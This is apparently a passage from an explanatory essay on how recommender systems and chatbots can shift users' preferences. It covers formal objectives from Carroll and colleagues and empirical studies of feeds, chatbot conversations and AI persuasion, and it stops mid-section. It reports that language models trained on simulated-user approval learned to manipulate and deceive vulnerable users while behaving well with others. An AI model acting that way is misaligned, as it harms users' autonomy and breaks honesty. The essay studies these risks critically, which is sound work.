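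A defender of real-time reward could say that if changing Bob would really be bad, the figures must be wrong. If Bob objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first showing far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own figures, and Bob could lower his again, without end. This is a good reply if the figures are bids for control over Bob's future. If they measured how well his life was going at each moment, neither version of Bob would be entitled to adjust them, but nobody can measure that from clicks.

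A case with smaller numbers is more damaging. Suppose that before a change, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and that after it she scores them at 25 and 20. As with Bob, influence changes her or keeps her changed, and doing nothing returns her to how she was. Doing nothing scores higher than influence both before and after the change. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence raises the total because it moves her into a state where everything scores higher, so the policy that earns the most is one she would reject both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect her two outlooks when they agree, which seems right unless the higher scores reflect some real benefit that neither outlook accounts for.

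An influence incentive means that a system gains by changing someone. This doesn't show that the influence is bad, but it is a reason to check whether the person would want the change. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman off the couch. The numbers in her example are exactly the same as in Bob's, but most people would be much less worried about her.

### When influence pays in the long run

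Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1, for what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP. The theorem assumes that:

- there are finitely many states and actions;
- the person has only two possible cognitive states, θ_N (natural) and θ_I (influenced), and starts in θ_N;
- each action has a certain outcome, with no element of chance;
- she moves to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach;
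- she can never move back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max r̄(π_N, s₀, θ_N) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π_N that never influence her, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any long enough horizon. In other words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, every best policy will change her once the horizon is long enough.

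A system takes a fixed number of steps and gives up a fixed amount of reward to reach the point where it can influence preferences. Its advantage afterwards keeps growing, so a long enough horizon will make up for any initial loss.

Bob's case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. If his change were permanent, the long-run average reward would be 100 with influence and 10 without it, and influence would still give a higher total reward from the third step on. If the permanently changed Bob scored the content at only 11, the long-run advantage would be 1 per step. This satisfies the theorem, but the system would need a horizon of at least 112 steps to make up for the loss in the first step. A program that planned only 50 steps ahead would not influence him.

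Many reinforcement-learning programs also discount later rewards, which the theorem doesn't allow for. If each step counted for 90% as much as the one before, the advantage of 1 per step would total at most 9, far less than the 110 lost in the first step compared with doing nothing. The theorem therefore shows that the incentive to change users depends heavily on whether changed users are more rewarding than unchanged ones, which a company can investigate in its own data. It doesn't show that every patient recommender will change its users.

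### Why a short horizon is not a cure

The obvious remedy for a system's incentive to influence preferences is to shorten its horizon. Researchers had disagreed about this, with some recommending myopic systems and others describing cases in which even a system that optimizes only one step ahead has that incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

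A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty recommendations to interest someone in a new subject, a system with a horizon of ten can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan increases reward. A longer horizon also gives the system more time to recover any reward it gives up to influence someone, as it does with Bob. Both effects are reasons to prefer short horizons.

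But a longer horizon can also take in losses that a short one leaves out. In one example, a system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait, stories whose headlines promise more than they deliver. Clickbait earns more from a user who still trusts the site, but it disillusions her, and she then responds less to anything the site shows her. A system with a horizon of one step shows her clickbait because her weaker responses come after that step. Once it plans further ahead and keeps updating its plan, it shows her ordinary news.

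According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They worry that the same change could lead a system to stop misleading people about individual videos and start encouraging them to use the site compulsively, which takes longer but yields more reward. They present this case as hypothetical and say it is unclear whether real recommenders find harmful strategies of this kind.

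There may not even be a single horizon length at which the incentive to influence people appears or disappears. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. With a horizon of one step, the system can't influence the person. With two to five steps it can, but doing nothing gives a higher total reward. Influence gives the higher total with any horizon from 6 to 15 steps, and doing nothing is better again from 16. A designer who found the system harmless at five steps and at twenty might wrongly conclude that it was harmless in between.

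It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommenders that choose one item at a time by predicting a long-term result, such as how long the user will stay on the site. YouTube described a system of this kind in 2016. Such a system looks myopic because it never plans a series of recommendations. But the company repeatedly puts it into use, records what happens, and retrains the predictions on the new records. The prediction for a video then reflects everything people watched after it, including what the system went on to recommend. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning would find.

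The horizon that matters is therefore the period over which a recommendation's results are measured. A company that scores each recommendation by whether the user is still a subscriber six months later has in effect chosen a six-month horizon, even if its engineers never use reinforcement learning. In practice, accurate long-term predictions are hard to make, users and videos keep changing, and many sites filter and rearrange recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had yet to study how much these complications limit a real system's ability to influence its users.

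## Evidence on whether AI systems shift what people want

A system can fail to change its users' preferences even when it would benefit from doing so, and it can change people in ways that bring it no benefit, so researchers have to observe people to find out whether and how they change. So far, researchers have mostly measured engagement, opinions about policies, feelings towards political opponents and ratings of chatbot conversations. These are easier to measure than values, but any of them can change while a person's values stay the same.

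### Simulated users

The early evidence comes from experiments with simulated users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and others, proposes a way to estimate, before a company deploys a recommender, how it would shift users' preferences. The method infers from users' behaviour how their preferences change. It then scores recommendations by the preferences a user started with and by those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Recommenders trained with a penalty for unwanted shifts stayed significantly closer to these standards than those trained without it.

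The estimated scores also correlated strongly with scores based on the simulated users' true preferences, which the researchers could look up. With real people, whose preferences can't be looked up, they would have to check whether the method predicts behaviour, but different preferences can produce the same clicks. For example, someone may keep watching angry political videos because she has come to like them or because she finds it hard to stop.

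In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, with the approval of simulated chatbot users as the reward. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The experiment measured the models' behaviour and the approval it earned. Because the simulated users had no values of their own, the experiment doesn't show what the same tactics would do to a person's values.

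Developers often train chatbots less directly, by training a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer and then rewarding the chatbot for answers that score well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a preference model at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's decision or moral judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the chatbot's answers did overall.

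This is less alarming than Williams and Carroll's result, though Sharma and colleagues admit that their program for classifying the answers was inconsistent. But a developer who relied on this preference model wouldn't train the behaviour out of the chatbot either.

### What engagement ranking shows people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 real Twitter (now X) users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second set is a rough inaction baseline, since it shows what people would see if the platform didn't rank tweets. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from.

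Differences are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary. Many social scientists would call a difference of 0.2 SD small. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD). Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08 SD). They reported these feelings just after reading a tweet, and the study doesn't show whether the feelings lasted.

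Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the tweets. This suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want, but it is not evidence that the algorithm gave them new wants.

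In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility towards opponents, but possibly more tweets that matched the reader's existing views. A company that followed its users' stated preferences might therefore avoid making them angrier but still entrench their existing beliefs.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

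To test whether a feed causes a change, researchers must alter it for some people and not others. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer before the 2024 US election, they recruited Democrats and Republicans willing to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model flagged political posts with at least four of eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

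After three days with an unaltered feed, participants spent a week with hostile posts moved down, hostile posts added, or no change. The 1,256 people who finished rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder.

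The researchers point out that partisan animosity in the United States took about three years to rise by this much. That comparison sounds dramatic partly because national averages move slowly. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while reading the more hostile feeds, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

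An average can hide a large change in a few people. If a feed made 2% of its users 50 degrees colder towards the other party and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 1 degree, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Piccardi and colleagues checked whether any groups, including supporters of each party, reacted differently, and found none that did. But the vulnerable minority in Williams and Carroll's simulations might not belong to any group that a survey records.

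The experiment offers little support for the idea that X gains by making people hostile. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they shared and favourited posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Still, people who saw more hostile posts favourited 5.5% of posts, against 4.5% in their control group. That difference could easily be chance among a few hundred people, but if it were real, a company with millions of users could detect it and train on it.

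### Switching the algorithm on and off

Before this, the best-known experiments had found little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some people's usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. They reported in 2023 that these people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but that their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Piccardi and colleagues mention a similar null result from Meta experiments on how much people saw from sources that shared their politics.

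Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

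| Outcome (differences in SD) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than people who stayed on the chronological one. They were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. These are opinions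 about current affairs, though a person's political priorities are closer to their values than their view of one politician is.

X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and those who switched it off kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. It might also explain the Meta result, although Meta's platforms may have had less effect to begin with.

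However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two columns of the table describe different people, and those in the first had chosen to avoid X's default feed. The contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed a person chooses and how she reacts to a new one.

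The experiment also raises a problem for the inaction baseline. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and the algorithm had influenced which accounts people chose to follow. If X used this feed to represent "doing nothing" for a long-time user, it would treat some of the algorithm's earlier influence as the user's own development.

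The shift in opinion may have been a by-product of how X's algorithm selected posts. The algorithm favoured posts with far more likes and showed more entertainment, either of which could explain why people used X more. These findings don't show that the algorithm changed opinions in order to increase engagement, or even that the new opinions increased it.

It is also unclear why rearranging posts for a week affected hostility between parties in Piccardi's experiment, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. One possible reason is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and moved them a long way, whereas X's algorithm changes many things at once. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. But the result fits equally well with feeds hardly affecting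 those identities.

### Asking a chatbot what is right

People also take moral questions to chatbots. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read users' messages. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which occurs when a user hands over moral judgements to the chatbot. In a severe case, a user might say that she trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

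Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. Moderate cases were about ten times as common. In a typical one, a user asks whether she was wrong in an argument with her partner, and Claude calls the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what she cares about in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them.

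These figures count conversations that might distort someone's values, not people whose values changed. Asking whether one was wrong is ordinary, and a person can ignore the answer. The classifications are also approximate. On a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model could meet that standard while often confusing mild cases with moderate ones.

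Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, and found none for value judgements in the main sample. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

The researchers' failure to find distorted value judgements is weak evidence that none occurred. They could see only one conversation at a time, and they relied on signs such as regret. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's view of her marriage would have no reason to regret doing so. The more completely a conversation had changed her values, the less likely this method would be to detect the change.

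User ratings have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including those in which users handed over moral judgements, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training a chatbot on these ratings might therefore reward it for taking over users' judgement.

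Conversations with signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted got fewer thumbs up than average. (The researchers did find some distorted value judgements in this sample, which over-represents unusual conversations.) Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see such conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. But the researchers compared ratings of different conversations, rather than asking the same people to rate the same conversation twice. They had also often identified the distorted conversations by the user's regret, so we would expect low ratings.

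Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs up than average. Their approval may come from the change itself, like that of Paul's vampires.

### Persuasion on request

The chatbots in those conversations weren't instructed to change anyone's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested what happens when chatbots are instructed to persuade. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, a persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

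Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an AI system moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics, spent hours on paid research and could win cash prizes. Of the people who opposed the proposal before talking to an AI system, 48% ended up supporting it.

The systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they could supply. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

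This suggests that the conversations mainly changed what people believed. Someone who cares about crime might come to support a policing bill because a chatbot gave her a dozen statistics about burglary. Her policy preference has changed, but she may still judge policies by the same values. If the statistics were false, the chatbot wronged her by misleading her, whether or not it changed her values.

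The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems persuade better when they tailor messages to the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages that matched people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and an earlier one by Hackenburg's group in which personalisation made only a small difference. The question matters because Williams and Carroll's models did most of their harm by treating vulnerable users differently.

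Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants to rate the policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers hadn't originally planned the follow-up, and it included only people who chose to answer.

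An effect of 1.9 points from a 14-minute conversation with a stranger is quite impressive, but it is far from the kind of change that makes someone put a child before her career.

### Lasting change, core values and refusal

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues covers a longer period than any of the feed experiments, but it tests the effects of one or a few conversations. Many people use a feed every day for years and may consult the same chatbot for just as long. Small effects could add up over that time, or they could fade as fast as new ones arrive. A seven-week trial can't distinguish these possibilities. A five-year trial might, but it would have to keep some people off their usual feed throughout, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had to switch feeds were already slightly more likely to drop out.

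None of the experiments measured core values directly, and Sharma and colleagues say that transcripts usually don't reveal them. Researchers could easily add a psychological questionnaire about values to a feed experiment, but they would still face the difficulty that Paul and Healy found in medical trials. If a feed made someone care more about loyalty, it might also raise her standard for what counts as loyal, so she could give the same answer as before even though her values had changed.

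It is hardest to find out whether people would have refused the change. Participants in an experiment agree to have their feeds altered, but that doesn't show they would accept new opinions as a result. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and people can't object to something they haven't noticed. Milli and colleagues came closest by asking whether people wanted to see more tweets like the ones they had just read, but someone can want fewer angry tweets without having a view on how reading them changes her.

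Researchers could ask people which changes in themselves they would refuse, then move a randomly chosen half of them off a feed they all already use and compare which changes occur in each half. They couldn't ethically do the reverse and assign people to a feed that pushes them towards a change they had just refused. The experiment on X suggests that this design would work badly for people who have used the feed for years, because they would keep following the accounts they had picked up while using it. It would work better for people who had only just joined.

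## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve

Suppose a company knew exactly how its feed would change each user, and how each user would rate the feed before and after any change. It would still have to decide which of those ratings its system should try to raise. Carroll and colleagues assume this much knowledge and compare eight objectives a designer could choose. One, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, and so favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The other seven score the steps by different preferences or restrict what the system may do.

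### The preferences a person ends up with

Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person has when the interaction is over:

U_final = Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the last of H steps. The objective assumes that people's judgement tends to improve, so they judge best when they look back. It formalizes retrospective endorsement and shares its weakness, because the system can produce the approval it is rewarded for.

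A system that plans only one step ahead leaves Bob alone under real-time reward, because he scores the first conspiracy theory at −100. The same system converts him under final reward. One conspiracy theory makes him a believer, and final reward uses the believer's score for that step instead of the original Bob's. The step therefore scores 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward. An annotator reads a whole answer before she rates it, so flattery or hidden faults in the answer can raise the rating. The resemblance is loose, because it depends on treating each word or fragment of the answer as a step that might change her preferences. Being charmed by an answer is also very different from acquiring new values.

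### The preferences a person starts with

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the beginning:

U_initial = Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

A developer who learns once what a user wants and then trains an assistant to provide it over many conversations uses roughly this objective. The objective looks safe because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no incentive to change them.

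An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows why this is wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. Initial reward reflects only the ambition he starts with, so an assistant that maximizes it makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs.

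Suppose that each step is a year, and that the ambitious Derek initially scores a year as a poet at 10 and any other year at 0 (these figures are invented). Ten years of poetry are then worth 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by the preferences he has while living through them. The assistant would act the same way even if he came to hate the life so much that he scored each year at −1,000.

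The assistant makes Derek a poet because he wanted to be one, not to change his preferences, but being a poet changes him anyway. A system that ignores people's later preferences has one less reason to influence them, since it gains nothing by making them easier to please. It can still change someone in the course of giving him what he first asked for.

In a stranger example, the system changes what a man wants in order to satisfy what he used to want. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and is aiming for two, a situation he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This result is worth 0, a perfect score, by his original preferences, but −5 by his new ones, because he is now worried and still missing his target. The example is artificial, but a fitness app could do something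 similar by exaggerating how far people need to walk.

Initial reward can also stop people from changing when they should. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. It then scores every step by those preferences, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost his belief and wanted the system to stop, it would show him more until he believed again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because a believer would probably ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

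An old objection to the present standard is that it can entrench bad values. Carroll and colleagues match initial reward to Parfit's present-aim theory, on which a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. The match isn't exact, because a person who follows her present standard this year can follow a different one next year, whereas under initial reward the first one applies throughout.

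A design by Tom Everitt and his co-authors is closer to the present standard. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the system plans at each step as if the person's current reward function would last, then plans again at the next step with the reward function the person has by then. It would keep Bob believing while he still believed, but leave him alone if he happened to lose his belief. It would make Derek a poet because he wanted it, and let him stop once he hated it. Stopping would revive his ambition, so the system would then make him a poet again.

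Under final reward, the result for Derek is even odder. The best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that his ambition returns and he approves of all the years he disliked.

### The preferences a person would have had

People also change their minds without any help from software, and natural-shift reward tries to allow for this. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

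U_natural = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The policy π_noop always does nothing, and P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t under that policy.

This avoids lock-in in Bob's case. If he starts as a believer, he would lose his belief after one step without the system. The best policy is therefore to show him a conspiracy theory at the first step, which he scores at 100 as a believer. The system should then leave him alone, because every later step is scored using his original outlook, without the belief.

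Derek is no better off. Without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious, so every year is scored by that ambition, and the assistant makes him a poet. The same thing happens to the reader who is disillusioned by clickbait. If she had been shown ordinary news, she would have kept trusting the site, so the system shows her clickbait and scores it by the tastes of a trusting reader, even though she stopped trusting the site some time ago.

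The objective also does not reward a system for improving on the natural course of events. If the man in therapy would never have questioned his thoughts by himself, natural-shift reward scores the chatbot by the preferences he would have if he still endorsed them.

Sebastian Farquhar and his co-authors proposed a related design, which also evaluates a system by how people's preferences would naturally develop. Like Everitt's, it aims to keep the system from learning during training that it can gain by changing people. Carroll and colleagues point out that both designs allow influence as a side effect, on the assumption that accidental influence is usually less harmful than influence the system has learned to exploit. The assumption is reasonable in some settings, but Farquhar's group found that it fails in their own simulated recommender. Derek's case also counts against it, since his misery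 is a side effect.

### Forbidding influence altogether

A stricter objective, constrained real-time reward, allows a system to please people from moment to moment only if it leaves the course of their preferences untouched:

maximise Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Here ξ^θ is the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. The system may use a policy π only if π makes every such sequence exactly as likely as doing nothing would.

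This rules out influence by definition, but also most of what the system could usefully do. In nearly all of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. One example is an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, is tired and scrolling on her phone. If the trainer got her to exercise, she would become energetic and want more nudges. Because that would change her cognitive state, the trainer cannot nudge her at all.

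The rule also forbids a system from preventing changes. If a man's friends were drawing him into conspiracy theories, the system couldn't slow this down, because that would alter the natural course of his preferences. A designer could relax the rule to permit small effects, but would then have to decide how small they should be and whether some directions of change are better than others.

Myopic reward takes a different approach and ignores the future. At each step the system maximises only

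R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

so it can't give up reward now in order to have an easier person to please later. Clickbait defeats this objective, because its costs come later. A myopic system also keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one, since another conspiracy theory is always the best next item for a believer. And some influence fits into a single step. A chatbot that wants approval for its next answer can guess the user's opinions and agree with them.

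### One correct set of preferences

Privileged reward picks out one cognitive state, θ*, and uses it to score everything:

U_privileged = Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This corresponds to the view that there is one correct utility function, which Pettigrew considered and rejected as an account of changing values. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea in AI to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", which says roughly that a system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything and is perfectly impartial.

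Nobody can enter such a state and report back. A developer could instead try to infer a person's real preferences by correcting her behaviour for bias, but theorists have shown that learning people's biases is impossible in general. If the developer misidentifies her real preferences, the system will consistently serve the wrong ones.

Privileged reward can also lead a person to lose the preferences it privileges. If θ* is Derek's ambition, the assistant will make him a poet who no longer has that ambition. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a correct reward function would already take his unhappiness into account, and the poet's life might be worth it anyway. The case mostly shows how bad it would be to mistake an ordinary ambition for the correct reward function.

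Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so an objective that depends only on those numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, and hardly anyone would want the recommender to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, a system may be unable to find it from the structure of the problem.

Even if the numbers are incomplete and a good enough method would have given Bob and Diana different ones, developers don't have such a method. Carroll and colleagues think it quite plausible that real methods would give similar figures in cases people judge very differently. A designer could choose a separate objective for each of the two cases by hand, but a social media company would have to do the same for every hobby, holiday destination and political party its system might interest people in.

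### Changes that every self accepts

The last of the eight objectives doesn't try to decide whose preferences are right. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π when R_θ scores every step. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the ParetoUD objective also requires the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning no other passing policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another.

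The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would rather withdraw from it. It avoids the need to put different selves on a common scale, because each self compares only its own totals. It is close to a rule that Pettigrew considered and replaced, which required the person to approve of a nudge both before and after it.

ParetoUD permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors would rather have either career than remain stuck. The system may therefore encourage either career. The test doesn't determine which, so the system has to choose arbitrarily or use some further rule.

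The selves usually disagree more than this. If a system shows Bob conspiracy theories at k of H steps, the result scores 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k under his original outlook. Doing nothing scores 10H, so showing him even one conspiracy theory fails the test, however much he would enjoy it as a believer.

The table gives the best policy that Carroll and colleagues find for each objective, when Bob starts with his original outlook and Diana starts tired. It leaves out privileged reward, which depends on the reward function chosen.

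| Objective | Bob and Diana | Derek | Reader who trusts the news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence them | Leave him alone | Ordinary news, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Influence them | Make him a poet until the last step | Ordinary news |
| Initial | Leave them alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave them alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Myopic | Leave them alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until she loses trust |
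| Constrained real-time | Leave them alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary news |
| ParetoUD | Leave them alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary news |

Only the last two objectives protect Bob, Derek and the reader, and they do it by doing nothing, so Diana stays on the couch.

The test is also strict because it lets the preferences of selves who may never exist rule out an action. Suppose a music app could introduce a woman to jazz, which she would love, or make other recommendations that would turn her into someone who despises it. That second person is reachable, so her reward function counts, and the app can't recommend jazz even if it would never make the other recommendations. A system that can change people in more ways is therefore allowed to do less for them. Some extra caution about powerful systems is sensible, but an unused ability to make the woman despise jazz seems a poor reason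 not to recommend it.

To apply the test, a designer also has to know how a person would score things after changes that haven't happened. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from people who are already in the relevant cognitive state. To predict what Bob would say as a believer, the designer would ask believers. This assumes that people in the same state evaluate things alike, which is more plausible for people who are tired than for people who have lost or found a religion.

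### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, so the choice of baseline can decide the result. The village woman now prefers the city but as a believer would prefer the village. If she will stay in the city unless an AI assistant intervenes, the assistant must not encourage her to return, because that would go against her present preferences. If she has already bought her train ticket and will go unless the assistant intervenes, it must not persuade her to stay, because that would go against the preferences she would have as a believer. The assistant's duty therefore depends on what she would do without it, even though her values are the same in both cases.

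Doing nothing is even harder to define for a system that people already use. In studies of social media, researchers most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline, though some have used random recommendations, another recommender or no platform at all. The experiment on X showed that a long-time user's chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence.

The problem is more acute with a companion chatbot. Suppose a man has talked to one every evening for three years. "Doing nothing" could mean that the chatbot stops replying tomorrow, which might change him more than anything it could say. It could mean that the chatbot carries on as before, but then its present influence is part of the baseline and the comparison doesn't measure it. Or it could mean that the chatbot had never existed. This last meaning is closest to what Carroll and colleagues intend, but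 nobody can observe how the man would have turned out without the chatbot.

Permanent changes cause a further difficulty. Suppose Bob's belief in conspiracy theories became permanent, and the company then made a new model of him. His original outlook would no longer be reachable, so it would no longer count as a veto. With only the believer's reward function left, showing him conspiracy theories would count as unambiguously desirable. The company could keep counting his old outlook, but it would have to decide how far back to go, since a man of fifty shouldn't be bound by every outlook he has held since he was fifteen.

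### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's weighted average is not among the eight objectives, but it is easy to write in the same form:

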